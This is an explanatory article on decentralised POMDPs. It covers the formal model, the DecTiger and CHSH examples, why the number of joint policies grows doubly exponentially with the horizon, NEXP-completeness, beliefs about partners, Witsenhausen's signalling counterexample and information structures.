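# Optimal policies for decentralised POMDPs, and why their cost grows doubly exponentially with the horizon

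## What is a decentralised POMDP, and what counts as solving one?

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is a mathematical model of a team of agents that act under uncertainty and cannot pool what they know. The agents all earn the same reward, but each sees only its own observations and chooses only its own actions, for a fixed number of time steps. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of two robots clearing rubbish from an office. One robot can carry a small bin, but a large bin takes both. Neither robot knows how full the distant bins are or what the other has just found. Sensor networks that have to save battery power and routers that see only their own queues raise the same difficulty.

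The ideas behind decentralised POMDPs are older than the name. The economists Jacob Marschak (in 1955) and Roy Radner (in 1962) studied teams whose members hold different information and share one payoff, a field that became known as team theory. In the 1970s, control theorists including Hans Witsenhausen worked on versions that unfold over time, under the heading of decentralised stochastic control. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, trace the model to both lines of work. The computer scientists Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman introduced the name in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000). They acknowledged that control theory already had such models, and that Leonid Peshkin and colleagues were using essentially the same one under another name. Nobody had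 yet worked out how much computation these models require.

### From one agent to several

The simplest model that a decentralised POMDP builds on is the Markov decision process (MDP), which dates from Richard Bellman's work in 1957. A single agent sees the state of its environment, *s*, and picks an action, *a*. It collects a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability Pr(s′ | s, a). This repeats for *h* steps, where *h* is the horizon. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent needs no memory, just a rule for each time step that maps states to actions. A planner can find the best rules by starting at the last step and working backwards, choosing an action for each state separately.

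A partially observable MDP (POMDP) hides the state. After each action the agent receives an observation *o*, which is a noisy or incomplete clue, with probability Pr(o | a, s′). One clue may not settle much, so the past now matters. Luckily the agent can boil the past down to a belief, a probability for each possible state, and update it by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Pr(o | a, s′) · Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

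The sum runs over the states the environment might have been in, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a sensor reports its side correctly 85% of the time. One reading of "left" raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. The belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so a POMDP policy can map beliefs to actions without using the rest of the history.

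The Dec-POMDP puts several agents into that setting. Formally it is a tuple ⟨D, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, h, b₀⟩:

- D is the set of agents, numbered 1 to *n*.
- S is a finite set of states.
- Aᵢ is the finite set of actions open to agent *i*. One action from each agent makes a joint action, **a**.
- T is the transition function, which gives Pr(s′ | s, **a**).
- R is the reward function. R(s, **a**) is a single number for the whole team.
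- Ωᵢ is the finite set of observations that agent *i* can receive. One from each agent makes a joint observation, **o**.
- O is the observation function, which gives Pr(**o** | **a**, s′). Agent *i* receives only its own part of **o**.
- h is the horizon.
- b₀ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

Definitions vary a little. The longer journal version of the 2000 paper, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues under the same title, assumes a single known starting state and requires the horizon to be shorter than the number of states. Their complexity results depend on the second condition.

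By design, the agents do not see one another's actions or the reward. A reward can reveal something about the hidden state, and the model's convention is that agents learn only through observations. The tuple also has no separate channel for messages, but agents can still communicate if the model includes actions that affect other agents' observations. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent has an action "mark blackboard" and another has an observation "mark on blackboard".

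Two close relatives are easy to confuse with the general model. A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' observations, put together, always reveal the state. Several robots that each know their own position exactly, in a world where positions are all that matters, form a Dec-MDP. The name suggests that the state is visible, but no single robot sees it. (If each agent could see the whole state by itself, the problem would collapse into an ordinary MDP with a larger set of actions.)

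A Dec-POMDP becomes a centralised POMDP when the agents share every observation instantly and without reducing their reward. One planner can then compute a joint belief from all the observations and choose the joint action as a single agent would. Oliehoek and Amato point out that the two models have the same tuple. The models differ only in the information each agent can act on. Agents can ignore extra information, so the best centralised policy has at least as high a value as the best decentralised one.

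| Model | Who decides | What a decider sees | What a policy turns into actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent | The state | States |
| POMDP | One agent | Its observations | Beliefs |
| Centralised POMDP | In effect, one planner for the team | Every agent's observations | Joint beliefs |
| Dec-MDP | Each agent separately | Its own observations, which reveal the state only when combined | Each agent's own history |
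| Dec-POMDP | Each agent separately | Its own observations, which may not reveal the state even when combined | Each agent's own history |

### Policies and their value

An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot run the belief update above, because the update requires the joint action and the joint observation, and the agent has only its own part of each. It can instead use its local observation history, the sequence of observations it has received so far. A local policy, πᵢ, gives agent *i* an action for every such history, from the empty one at the start up to those of length h − 1. We can picture it as a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation. A decision rule is the part of a policy that covers a single time step. A joint policy, π, consists of one local policy for each agent, and the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

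The value of a joint policy is the total reward that the team can expect from following it:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, **a**₀) + R(s₁, **a**₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, **a**ₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ]

The expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions and the observations. To compute it, write **ō** for the joint history so far and **a** for the joint action that π prescribes there. Then

V(s, **ō**) = R(s, **a**) + Σ Pr(s′ | s, **a**) · Pr(**o** | **a**, s′) · V(s′, **ōo**)

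where the sum runs over every next state s′ and joint observation **o**, **ōo** is the history with **o** added, and the value after the last step is zero. Averaging V over b₀ at the empty history gives V(π).

These policies contain no randomness, but this does not lower the best expected reward the team can achieve. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, prove that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has at least one optimal joint policy that is deterministic. If the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent that randomises is in effect choosing a deterministic policy at random, so the team's expected reward is an average over the policies it might choose. The best of these does at least as well as the average, so the agent can use that one every time. Replacing each agent's policy in this way, one agent at a time,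 removes all the randomness without lowering the expected reward. The argument relies on the agents sharing a reward. In a game between rivals, an agent can do worse by being predictable.

Deterministic policies also let each agent keep a history of only its observations, because it can work out its past actions from those observations and its policy.

All planning is done before the agents start acting, and it can be centralised. A planner with the full model computes a joint policy and gives each agent its part, which the agent then carries out on its own. At run time the agents do not know each other's observations, but they do know each other's policies, as Nair, Tambe and colleagues note in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003).

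### DecTiger

The same paper introduced DecTiger, a small test problem that researchers still use. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. Behind one door is a tiger, and behind the other is a treasure. The two states, "tiger left" and "tiger right", are equally likely at the start. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door, and it then hears the tiger on the left or on the right. If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears the correct side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and both agents hear left or right with equal probability, so they learn nothing about where it is.

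| Joint action | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open the left door | −50 | +20 |
| Both open the right door | +20 | −50 |
| The agents open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, the other opens the left door | −101 | +9 |
| One listens, the other opens the right door | +9 | −101 |

If the agents open a door together, the treasure is worth more and the tiger does less damage than if one agent opens it alone.

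The reset is peculiar because an agent that listens while its partner opens a door hears "left" or "right" as usual, so it cannot tell that anything has happened. Oliehoek and colleagues say it would arguably be more natural to end the episode at that point, or to let the agents notice what they have found. In *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, Karabulut and Braun (2026) describe the reset as a way to keep the game going.

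In a two-step game with the tiger on the left, both agents first listen, and the team loses 2. With probability 0.7225 both hear "left", with probability 0.0225 both hear "right", and with probability 0.255 they hear different things. If agent 1 hears "left" and agent 2 hears "right", each is 85% sure of where the tiger is, but agent 2 is wrong and neither can know that they disagree. If both then act on what they heard, agent 1 opens the right-hand door, agent 2 opens the left-hand door, and the team loses 100.

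Averaged over all the sounds they could have heard, if both agents open a door based on one sound, they earn 0.7225 × 20 + 0.255 × (−100) + 0.0225 × (−50) = −12.175 at the second step. If only one opens a door and the other listens, the average is −7.5. If both listen again, it is −2. None of the 81 possible pairs of second-step rules beats that, so the best joint policy for two steps is for both agents to listen twice, for a total of −4.

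If the agents shared their observations, they would open the safer door together whenever those observations agreed, and listen otherwise. Their expected reward would be 12.815 at the second step and 10.815 overall. The doors, tiger and hearing accuracy are the same in both cases, so the gap between −4 and 10.815 is due entirely to keeping the observations private. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) studies an intermediate case with the same rewards, where agents who both listen have a 75% chance of passing on their histories.

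With a third step, listening before opening a door becomes worthwhile even if the agents can't share what they hear. Each agent listens twice, opens the door away from the tiger if it heard the same side both times, and otherwise listens again. Oliehoek and Amato give this as an optimal joint policy for horizon 3, and its value under the value formula is about 5.19. The agents have to agree on the timing in advance. Koops, Jansen and colleagues, in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (2023), note that without such coordination one agent's action could invalidate the other's beliefs.

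### What counts as a solution

Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly means finding a joint policy with the highest possible value. Some methods are designed to meet a weaker standard. An epsilon-optimal joint policy has a value within a stated amount, epsilon, of the best. A person-by-person optimal joint policy is one that no single agent can improve by changing only its own part, which can be a much weaker property than optimality. For example, in DecTiger with a single step, the expected reward is −15 if both agents open the left door. If one agent switched to listening, the expected reward would fall to −46, and if one switched to the right door, it would fall to −100. Neither agent can therefore improve the policy alone, although the expected reward would be −2 if both listened.

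Complexity theory deals with yes/no questions, so to study how hard it is to solve a Dec-POMDP exactly, Bernstein and colleagues turn the optimisation problem into one: given a Dec-POMDP and a threshold K, is there a joint policy with a value of at least K? Anyone who could find the best joint policy and its value could answer this question for every K, so optimising is at least as hard as answering it.

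Theorists classify such questions by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the length of the input, *n*. Here the input is the description of the model, including its tables of probabilities and rewards.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in at most some fixed power of *n* steps.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula is the standard example, since the assignment itself is the proof.
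- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of nᵏ steps for some constant k.
- NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P: its "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. The proofs themselves may be exponentially long.

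Each class contains the ones before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, and therefore smaller than NEXP. Most also believe that P differs from NP and that EXP differs from NEXP, but no one has proved either.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, the threshold question is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs. Bernstein and colleagues proved that it is NEXP-complete for Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents.

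## Why do the possible joint policies multiply doubly exponentially with the horizon?

A local policy assigns an action to every local observation history the agent might have. The number of these histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of ways to assign actions to them grows exponentially with the number of histories. The number of possible policies therefore grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

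### Counting the policies

An agent takes its first action before it has observed anything, so at that point it can have only one history, the empty one. After one step it has one of |Ωᵢ| histories, after two steps one of |Ωᵢ|², and it takes its last action after h − 1 observations. For an agent with at least two possible observations, the total is

Hᵢ = 1 + |Ωᵢ| + |Ωᵢ|² + … + |Ωᵢ|^(h−1) = (|Ωᵢ|^h − 1) / (|Ωᵢ| − 1)

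The agent can take any of its |Aᵢ| actions at each of these histories, and each combination of choices is a different policy, so it has |Aᵢ|^Hᵢ local policies. Karabulut and Braun draw a small case with two actions, two observations and two steps, which gives three histories and 2³ = 8 policies. A joint policy takes one local policy from each agent, so the number of joint policies is the product of the agents' numbers of local policies. If all *n* agents have |A| actions and |Ω| observations, and hence the same number of histories H, the team has |A|^(nH) joint policies.

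We can also count the policies one step at a time. A local policy for h + 1 steps consists of a first action and, for each possible observation, an h-step policy to use afterwards. With two observations, adding a step squares the number of local policies and then multiplies it by |A|. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so the number of digits grows exponentially with the horizon.

Each agent in DecTiger has three actions and two observations, which gives 2^h − 1 histories per agent and 3^(2(2^h − 1)) joint policies:

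| Horizon | Histories per agent | Local policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about 2.1 × 10^14 |
| 5 | 31 | about 6.2 × 10^14 | about 3.8 × 10^29 |
| 6 | 63 | about 1.1 × 10^30 | about 1.3 × 10^60 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 6.5 × 10^1953 | about 4.2 × 10^3907 |

The number of observations contributes most to this growth. An extra action only raises the base of the formula, and an extra agent adds one more H to the exponent, but extra observations make H itself grow faster. In Cooperative Box Pushing, another standard test problem, two agents with four actions and five observations each have about 17 million joint policies for two steps and about 7 × 10^187 for four. An agent with only one possible observation learns nothing from its observations. It has one history per step, so its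 policy is a list of *h* actions, and there are |A|^h such lists, which is a single exponential.

### What brute force costs

Since there are finitely many joint policies, and at least one deterministic policy is optimal, a planner could simply evaluate them all and keep the best. Evaluating one policy means filling in a value for every pair of a state and a joint history. Karabulut and Braun give a cost that grows like |S| · |Ω|^(nh). (This counts the pairs. Averaging over the next states for each pair can add another factor of |S|, which makes little difference here.) Brute force repeats that work for every joint policy, so its total cost grows like

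|A|^(nH) · |S| · |Ω|^(nh)

The number of states appears only in the cost of evaluation and has no effect on how many policies there are.

For DecTiger with 12 steps, a computer can easily evaluate one joint policy, which takes about 11 million values, but exhaustive search must evaluate about 10^3907 of them. A machine that evaluated a billion joint policies per second at any horizon would need about five thousandths of a second for horizon 3, more than two days for horizon 4 and about 12 trillion years for horizon 5. When Nair and colleagues introduced the problem, they ran the exhaustive search only for horizons 2 and 3.

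### A large count does not make a problem hard

Koops and colleagues have nevertheless solved DecTiger exactly for horizon 12, so it must be possible to find the best joint policy without checking every one. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, likewise found that on many benchmarks the computation their exact methods needed grew far more slowly than doubly exponentially with the horizon.

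The number of candidates is generally a poor guide to how hard it is to find the best one. For example, sixty numbers can be arranged in about 8 × 10^81 orders, yet any computer can sort them instantly.

A single-agent POMDP also has doubly exponentially many policies. If one agent faced the tiger alone, with the same three actions and two observations, it would have about 6.5 × 10^1953 policies for 12 steps. Yet Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the single-agent threshold question is only PSPACE-complete, which means it can be answered with polynomial memory. A program with *m* bits of memory can pass through only about 2^m configurations before it stops or loops forever, so the threshold question takes at most exponential time to answer, despite the doubly exponential number of policies.

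The answer is that a lone agent's belief depends only on what it has done and observed so far. It doesn't depend on what the agent would have done if it had heard something else. Let θ be a history of the agent's actions and observations, and let *b* be its belief after θ. The most reward it can expect from there on is

V(θ) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) · V(θao) ]

where θao is the history after the agent takes action *a* and observes *o*, and V is zero after the last step. A planner can start with the longest histories, choose the best action at each one separately, and then work back to the start. (The histories have to include actions here because a planner working backwards has not yet decided what the agent will do earlier on.)

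What saves the work is a simple piece of algebra. Suppose the agent has one action left and is about to hear either "left" or "right". Let f(a) be its expected reward from action *a* after "left", weighted by the probability of hearing "left", and let g(a′) be the same for action a′ after "right". Then

max over a and a′ of [ f(a) + g(a′) ] = maxₐ f(a) + maxₐ′ g(a′)

The left-hand side compares 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of actions, and the right-hand side compares 3 + 3 = 6 single actions. This small saving applies at every branch of the tree. Over 12 steps, the lone agent has about 435 million histories with three actions to compare at each, so the planner makes about 1.3 billion comparisons instead of evaluating 10^1953 policies. Polynomial memory is enough because the planner can follow one branch at a time, storing only the current history and the running totals along it.

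### Two agents and two bits

With two agents the algebra fails, as a very small game shows. The game is called CHSH, after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, whose work on quantum mechanics it restates. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes it. Each of two agents sees a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and answers with a bit. They can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once they have seen their bits. The team wins if the XOR of their answers equals the AND of the bits they saw. XOR (written ⊕) is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, and AND is 1 only if both bits are 1. So the agents must give different answers if they both saw 1, and the same answer otherwise.

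This game is a Dec-POMDP with two steps. The first action does nothing. The state then moves at random to one of the four pairs of bits, and each agent observes its own bit and gives its answer as the second action. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The two observations together determine the state exactly, so the game is also a Dec-MDP.

Let p₀ and p₁ be agent 1's answers after seeing 0 and 1, and let q₀ and q₁ be agent 2's. A joint policy that always wins would have to meet four requirements:

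| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | p₀ ⊕ q₀ = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p₀ ⊕ q₁ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p₁ ⊕ q₀ = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | p₁ ⊕ q₁ = 1 |

Now combine all four left-hand sides with XOR. Each of the four answers appears exactly twice, and any bit XORed with itself is 0, so the result must be 0. The right-hand sides combine to give 1. The requirements contradict one another, and no joint policy can meet more than three of them. If both agents always answer 0, they meet the first three, so the best joint policy wins 3/4 of the time. (There are 16 combinations of answers. The number of requirements that a combination breaks is always odd, and it turns out that eight of them win 3/4 of the time and the other eight win 1/4.)

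A centralised planner that sees both bits always wins. It answers 0 and 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 and 0 otherwise.

As in any Dec-POMDP, the agents can't do better by tossing coins to choose their actions. *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game* (2026) notes that in two-player games of this kind, this holds even if both players see the same coin toss.

Agents that share quantum entanglement can win with probability above 3/4. Cleve and colleagues describe agents that each hold one of two entangled particles and use their bit to choose which measurement to make. These agents win with probability cos²(π/8), or about 0.85, without communicating. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) shows that entanglement allows strictly more joint policies than shared randomness does, though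 fewer than free communication. But the local policies of an ordinary Dec-POMDP are functions from histories to actions, and they provably cannot win with probability above 3/4. In the experiments of *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ordinary learning agents that played the game repeatedly levelled off at or below 3/4.

### Choices that depend on histories that never happened

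Planning history by history breaks down when we try to fill in the answers one at a time. Suppose agent 1 answers 0 if it sees 0. If agent 2 sees 0, it should also answer 0 to match. But agent 2 can't tell whether agent 1 saw 0 or 1, and the answers must match in both cases, so agent 1 should also answer 0 if it sees 1. Agent 2 should then answer 1 if it sees 1, so that the answers differ when both bits are 1. When agent 2 sees 1, though, agent 1 may have seen 0, and then the answers must match. So agent 1 should answer 1 if it sees 0, which contradicts the initial assumption.

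Each answer looks reasonable given the one before it, but no set of answers wins for every pair of bits. As a result, we can't judge an answer without knowing what the same agent would have done with the other bit. Suppose agent 2 will answer 0 if it sees 1, and agent 1 has just seen 1. If agent 1 would also have answered 0 to a 0, then 0 is a good answer now, because the team can still win 3/4 of the time. If agent 1 would have answered 1 to a 0, then answering 0 now is a mistake, because the team can win at most 1/4 of the time, however agent 2 responds to a 0. By answering 1 instead, the team can again win 3/4 of the time. Agent 1 knows that it did not see a 0, but its plan for a 0 still matters because agent 2 has to choose a single answer that works as well as possible across both bits agent 1 might have seen.

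Koops and colleagues make this coupling explicit in their formulation of the general problem. They start with policies that let every agent's action depend on the joint history, as if the agents shared everything. They then require each agent to take the same action in any two joint histories that give it the same local history. Without this constraint, a planner could choose a joint action for each joint history separately. In the two-bit game, it would have eight free choices, one for each agent at each of the four pairs of bits. The constraint leaves only four choices, each of which affects the outcome for two pairs.

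So the planner has to choose a whole decision rule for each agent at once. Oliehoek and colleagues, in their work on Q-value functions, therefore treat each time step as a Bayesian game. This is a one-shot game with private information, in which a solution maps each piece of private information an agent might have to an action.

The cost of this builds up quickly. Take DecTiger with the decision rules for the first *t* steps already fixed, and suppose that the planner only has to choose the actions for one final step. There are 4^t joint histories and nine joint actions. If the agents shared their observations, the planner would compare nine joint actions at each joint history, which makes 9 × 4^t options. If they don't, each agent has 2^t local histories, and there are 9^(2^t) joint decision rules:

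| Steps already fixed | Options if observations are shared | Joint decision rules if they are private |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 81 |
| 2 | 144 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 576 | 43,046,721 |
| 5 | 9,216 | about 3.4 × 10^30 |

In longer problems an agent's action can also change what its partner observes later, which ties decisions together across time as well.

Fixing one agent's policy makes the other agent's choices separate again. Nair and colleagues show that if agent 2's policy is fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary single-agent POMDP whose hidden state includes agent 2's observation history. Agent 1 can then work backwards, choosing the best action at each of its own histories. In the two-bit game, for instance, if agent 2 always answers 0, agent 1 should answer 0 when it sees a 0, and its answer to a 1 makes no difference.

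This suggests that, for two agents, computing agent 1's best reply to each of agent 2's policies is a better method than brute force. In DecTiger with four steps, it replaces 2.1 × 10^14 evaluations with about 14 million single-agent problems. But this only reduces the number of joint policies to its square root, which is still doubly exponential. With six steps, there are about 10^30 single-agent problems. The proof of NEXP-completeness addresses whether any method could avoid this kind of growth on every problem.

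## How does private information change what each agent must reason about?

A lone agent in a POMDP only has to estimate the state. An agent in a team also has to predict what its partners will do, and their actions depend on observations it has not seen.

### Beliefs about what a partner has observed

Suppose both agents in DecTiger listen once, and agent 1 hears "left". Like a lone agent, it can be 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. But the reward for its next action also depends on what agent 2 does, and so on what agent 2 heard. Agent 1 therefore needs a probability for each combination:

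| | Agent 2 heard "left" | Agent 2 heard "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

The first column adds up to 0.745, so agent 1 should be about 75% sure that agent 2 also heard "left".

Nair and colleagues define an agent's belief in this way. With two agents, let b₁(s, ō₂) be the probability, for agent 1, that the state is *s* and that agent 2's history is ō₂. If agent 1 takes action a₁ and then observes o₁, its new belief is

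b₁′(s′, ō₂o₂) = Σₛ b₁(s, ō₂) · Pr(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · Pr(o₁, o₂ | a₁, a₂, s′) / Pr(o₁ | b₁, a₁)

where a₂ = π₂(ō₂) is the action that agent 2's policy prescribes after ō₂. This is Bayes' rule again.

Agent 1 can't do this calculation without knowing π₂, which affects even its estimate of where the tiger is. Say agent 1 listens twice and hears "left" both times. If agent 2's policy is also to listen twice, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. If agent 2's policy is to open a door at the second step whatever it hears, the tiger has moved at random and the probability is 0.5. If its policy is to open a door at the second step only after hearing "left", the probability is about 0.59.

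The belief also grows over time. After *t* observations it has |S| · |Ω₂|^t entries, which comes to 4,096 by the last decision of a 12-step DecTiger, while a lone agent's belief would still have two. With no final step, the number of possible histories has no limit. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (2021) avoids this by giving the other agents a fixed number of memory states, which the remaining agent can track instead of their histories.

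If agent 1 doesn't know agent 2's policy, it might try to predict agent 2's action from agent 2's beliefs. But those beliefs include guesses about agent 1, so agent 1 needs a belief about agent 2's belief about agent 1's belief, and so on "ad infinitum" (*Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, 2023). This regress arises in interactive POMDPs, a model that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi set out in 2005. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) describes how updating one agent's belief requires updating the other's, which requires updating the first agent's again. The usual remedy is to stop after a chosen number of levels and have the agent at the lowest level solve an ordinary POMDP.

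A Dec-POMDP planner avoids the regress of beliefs about beliefs because each policy is a table that maps histories to actions. Once agent 1 has agent 2's table and a probability for each of agent 2's histories, it can predict agent 2's actions without reasoning about what agent 2 believes.

The planner can't compute the beliefs until it has chosen the policies, but the beliefs would help it choose them. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) adds that agents with different information will generally disagree about the state and about future costs. A planner therefore can't use a single private belief for the whole team, as it would for a lone agent.

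### Actions that carry information

*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) considers agents that can see one another's actions. If agent 1 knows agent 2's policy, each action it sees is evidence about what agent 2 had observed. Agent 2 may then have a reason to choose actions that make its observations easy to infer, even if those actions earn less reward by themselves. This is called signalling. An agent can also signal through an action's effect on what its partner observes.

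The classic example is a problem that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968. Its states, observations and actions are real numbers, so it isn't one of the finite Dec-POMDPs defined earlier, but it is the same kind of team problem with two steps:

1. A state X₀ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Controller 1 sees X₀ exactly and adds U₁ to it, which gives X₁ = X₀ + U₁.
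3. Controller 2 sees Y = X₁ + N, where N is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It subtracts U₂, which leaves X₂ = X₁ − U₂.

The team wants to end near zero without making controller 1 work too hard, so it minimises

J = k² E[U₁²] + E[X₂²]

Controller 1 observes perfectly but is penalised for acting, while controller 2 observes poorly but acts without penalty. Zhao, Oechtering and Le Treust (2024) explain in *Joint Communication and Control* that controller 2 should always subtract its best estimate of X₁ given its observation Y, so the hard part is choosing controller 1's rule.

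The standard test case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. Zhu and Başar (2026), in *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling*, work through several rules for it:

| What controller 1 does | Cost of its action | Remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.9615 | 0.9615 |
| Cancels X₀ completely | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses the best linear rule | 0.0017 | 0.9583 | 0.96 |
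| Moves the state to +4 or −4, keeping its sign | 0.3634 | 0.0020 | 0.3654 |

A linear rule multiplies X₀ by a constant, so X₁ can still take any value, and noise of size 1 makes nearby values hard to tell apart. A linear rule can make the remaining error small only by shrinking X₁ almost to zero, which adds nearly as much to the total as cancelling X₀ completely. (Removing 96% of X₀ gives a total of 0.96, the same as removing the 4% used in the table.) The two-point rule leaves X₁ large but easy to identify, because controller 2 only has to tell +4 from −4, and it gets the sign wrong about three times in 100,000. Zhu and Başar calculate that the best choice of points, with the best reply from controller 2, lowers the total to about 0.3648.

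Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, found numerically that linear rules are best for some values of σ and k. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, then proved exactly when a linear rule is optimal. If σ is at most ½, a linear rule is optimal for every positive k. For larger σ, a linear rule is optimal only when k is at or above a threshold, which rises towards 2 as σ grows. Below the threshold, every optimal first controller is non-linear. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, so the standard case, with k = 0.2, is far below it.

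The advantage of signalling doesn't depend on Gaussian noise either. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) show that in versions of the problem with bounded noise, rules that round the state to separated points can beat linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Information structures

Witsenhausen's problem was a counterexample because it has linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, a combination for which linear rules are optimal when one controller remembers everything. What makes it different is its information structure, or "who knows what and when", in the words of Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*. Control theorists treat each agent at each time step as a separate decision-maker and distinguish three cases:

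- **Classical:** every decision-maker knows everything that earlier decision-makers observed and did.
- **Quasi-classical, or partially nested:** if an earlier action can affect what a decision-maker knows, that decision-maker also has the information on which the action was based.
- **Non-classical:** an earlier action can affect what some decision-maker knows, but that decision-maker lacks the information behind it.

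Under the quasi-classical condition stated in *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026), if an earlier decision-maker's action influences a later one's information I₂, then I₂ must include the earlier one's information I₁ (I₁ ⊆ I₂). Witsenhausen's problem violates this condition because controller 1's action U₁ affects controller 2's observation Y, but controller 2 never learns X₀, which controller 1 observes.

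In a quasi-classical problem, agents have no reason to signal, because any agent that an action could inform already has the information it was based on. *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Teams* (2016) notes that linear rules are optimal in both classical and quasi-classical problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

Agents in a quasi-classical structure still need to think about their partners' observations. The two-bit CHSH game is quasi-classical because neither agent's action affects the bit that the other sees, but its four answers have to be chosen together. DecTiger is non-classical because when agent 1 opens a door, it changes what agent 2 hears next, and agent 2 doesn't know which sounds led agent 1 to open it.

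### Getting stuck by improving one agent at a time

Since the agents' policies depend on one another, a planner might fix all but one of them, improve that one, and then move on to the next agent. The team's value never falls, but the process can stop too early. It stops at a person-by-person optimal joint policy π*, which satisfies

V(πᵢ*, π₋ᵢ*) ≥ V(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*) for every agent *i* and every local policy πᵢ

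where π₋ᵢ* stands for the other agents' policies. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which all players have the same payoff. A globally optimal joint policy also has to beat every alternative in which several agents change at once.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the gap with a game that has one step and nothing to observe:

| | Agent 2 plays *a* | Agent 2 plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
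| **Agent 1 plays *a*** | 2 | −10 |
| **Agent 1 plays *b*** | −10 | 6 |

If both agents play *a*, the team earns 2. If either agent switched alone, the team would earn −10, so the policy is person-by-person optimal, although the team could earn 6 if both switched.

Where the search ends depends on where it starts. Suppose agent 2 initially plays *a* with probability *q*. Agent 1 then expects 2q − 10(1 − q) = 12q − 10 from *a* and −10q + 6(1 − q) = 6 − 16q from *b*, so it should play *a* if *q* is above 4/7. At q = 0.9, the two values are 0.8 and −8.4, so agent 1 chooses *a*, agent 2 does the same in reply, and the search stops with the team earning 2. At q = 0.1, the values are −8.8 and 4.4, so both agents choose *b* and the team earns 6. If both agents play *a* with probability exactly 4/7, neither can improve alone, and the team earns about −3.14, less than at either of the other two stopping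 points.

The same thing happens in a version of DecTiger that Nair and colleagues tried, in which the agents lose nothing, instead of 50, when they open the right-hand door together and find the tiger. Over two steps they can earn 20 by opening that door together both times. The search sometimes stopped at −4, the value of listening twice, because an agent that opens a door while its partner listens still risks losing 101, so neither has a reason to open a door alone.

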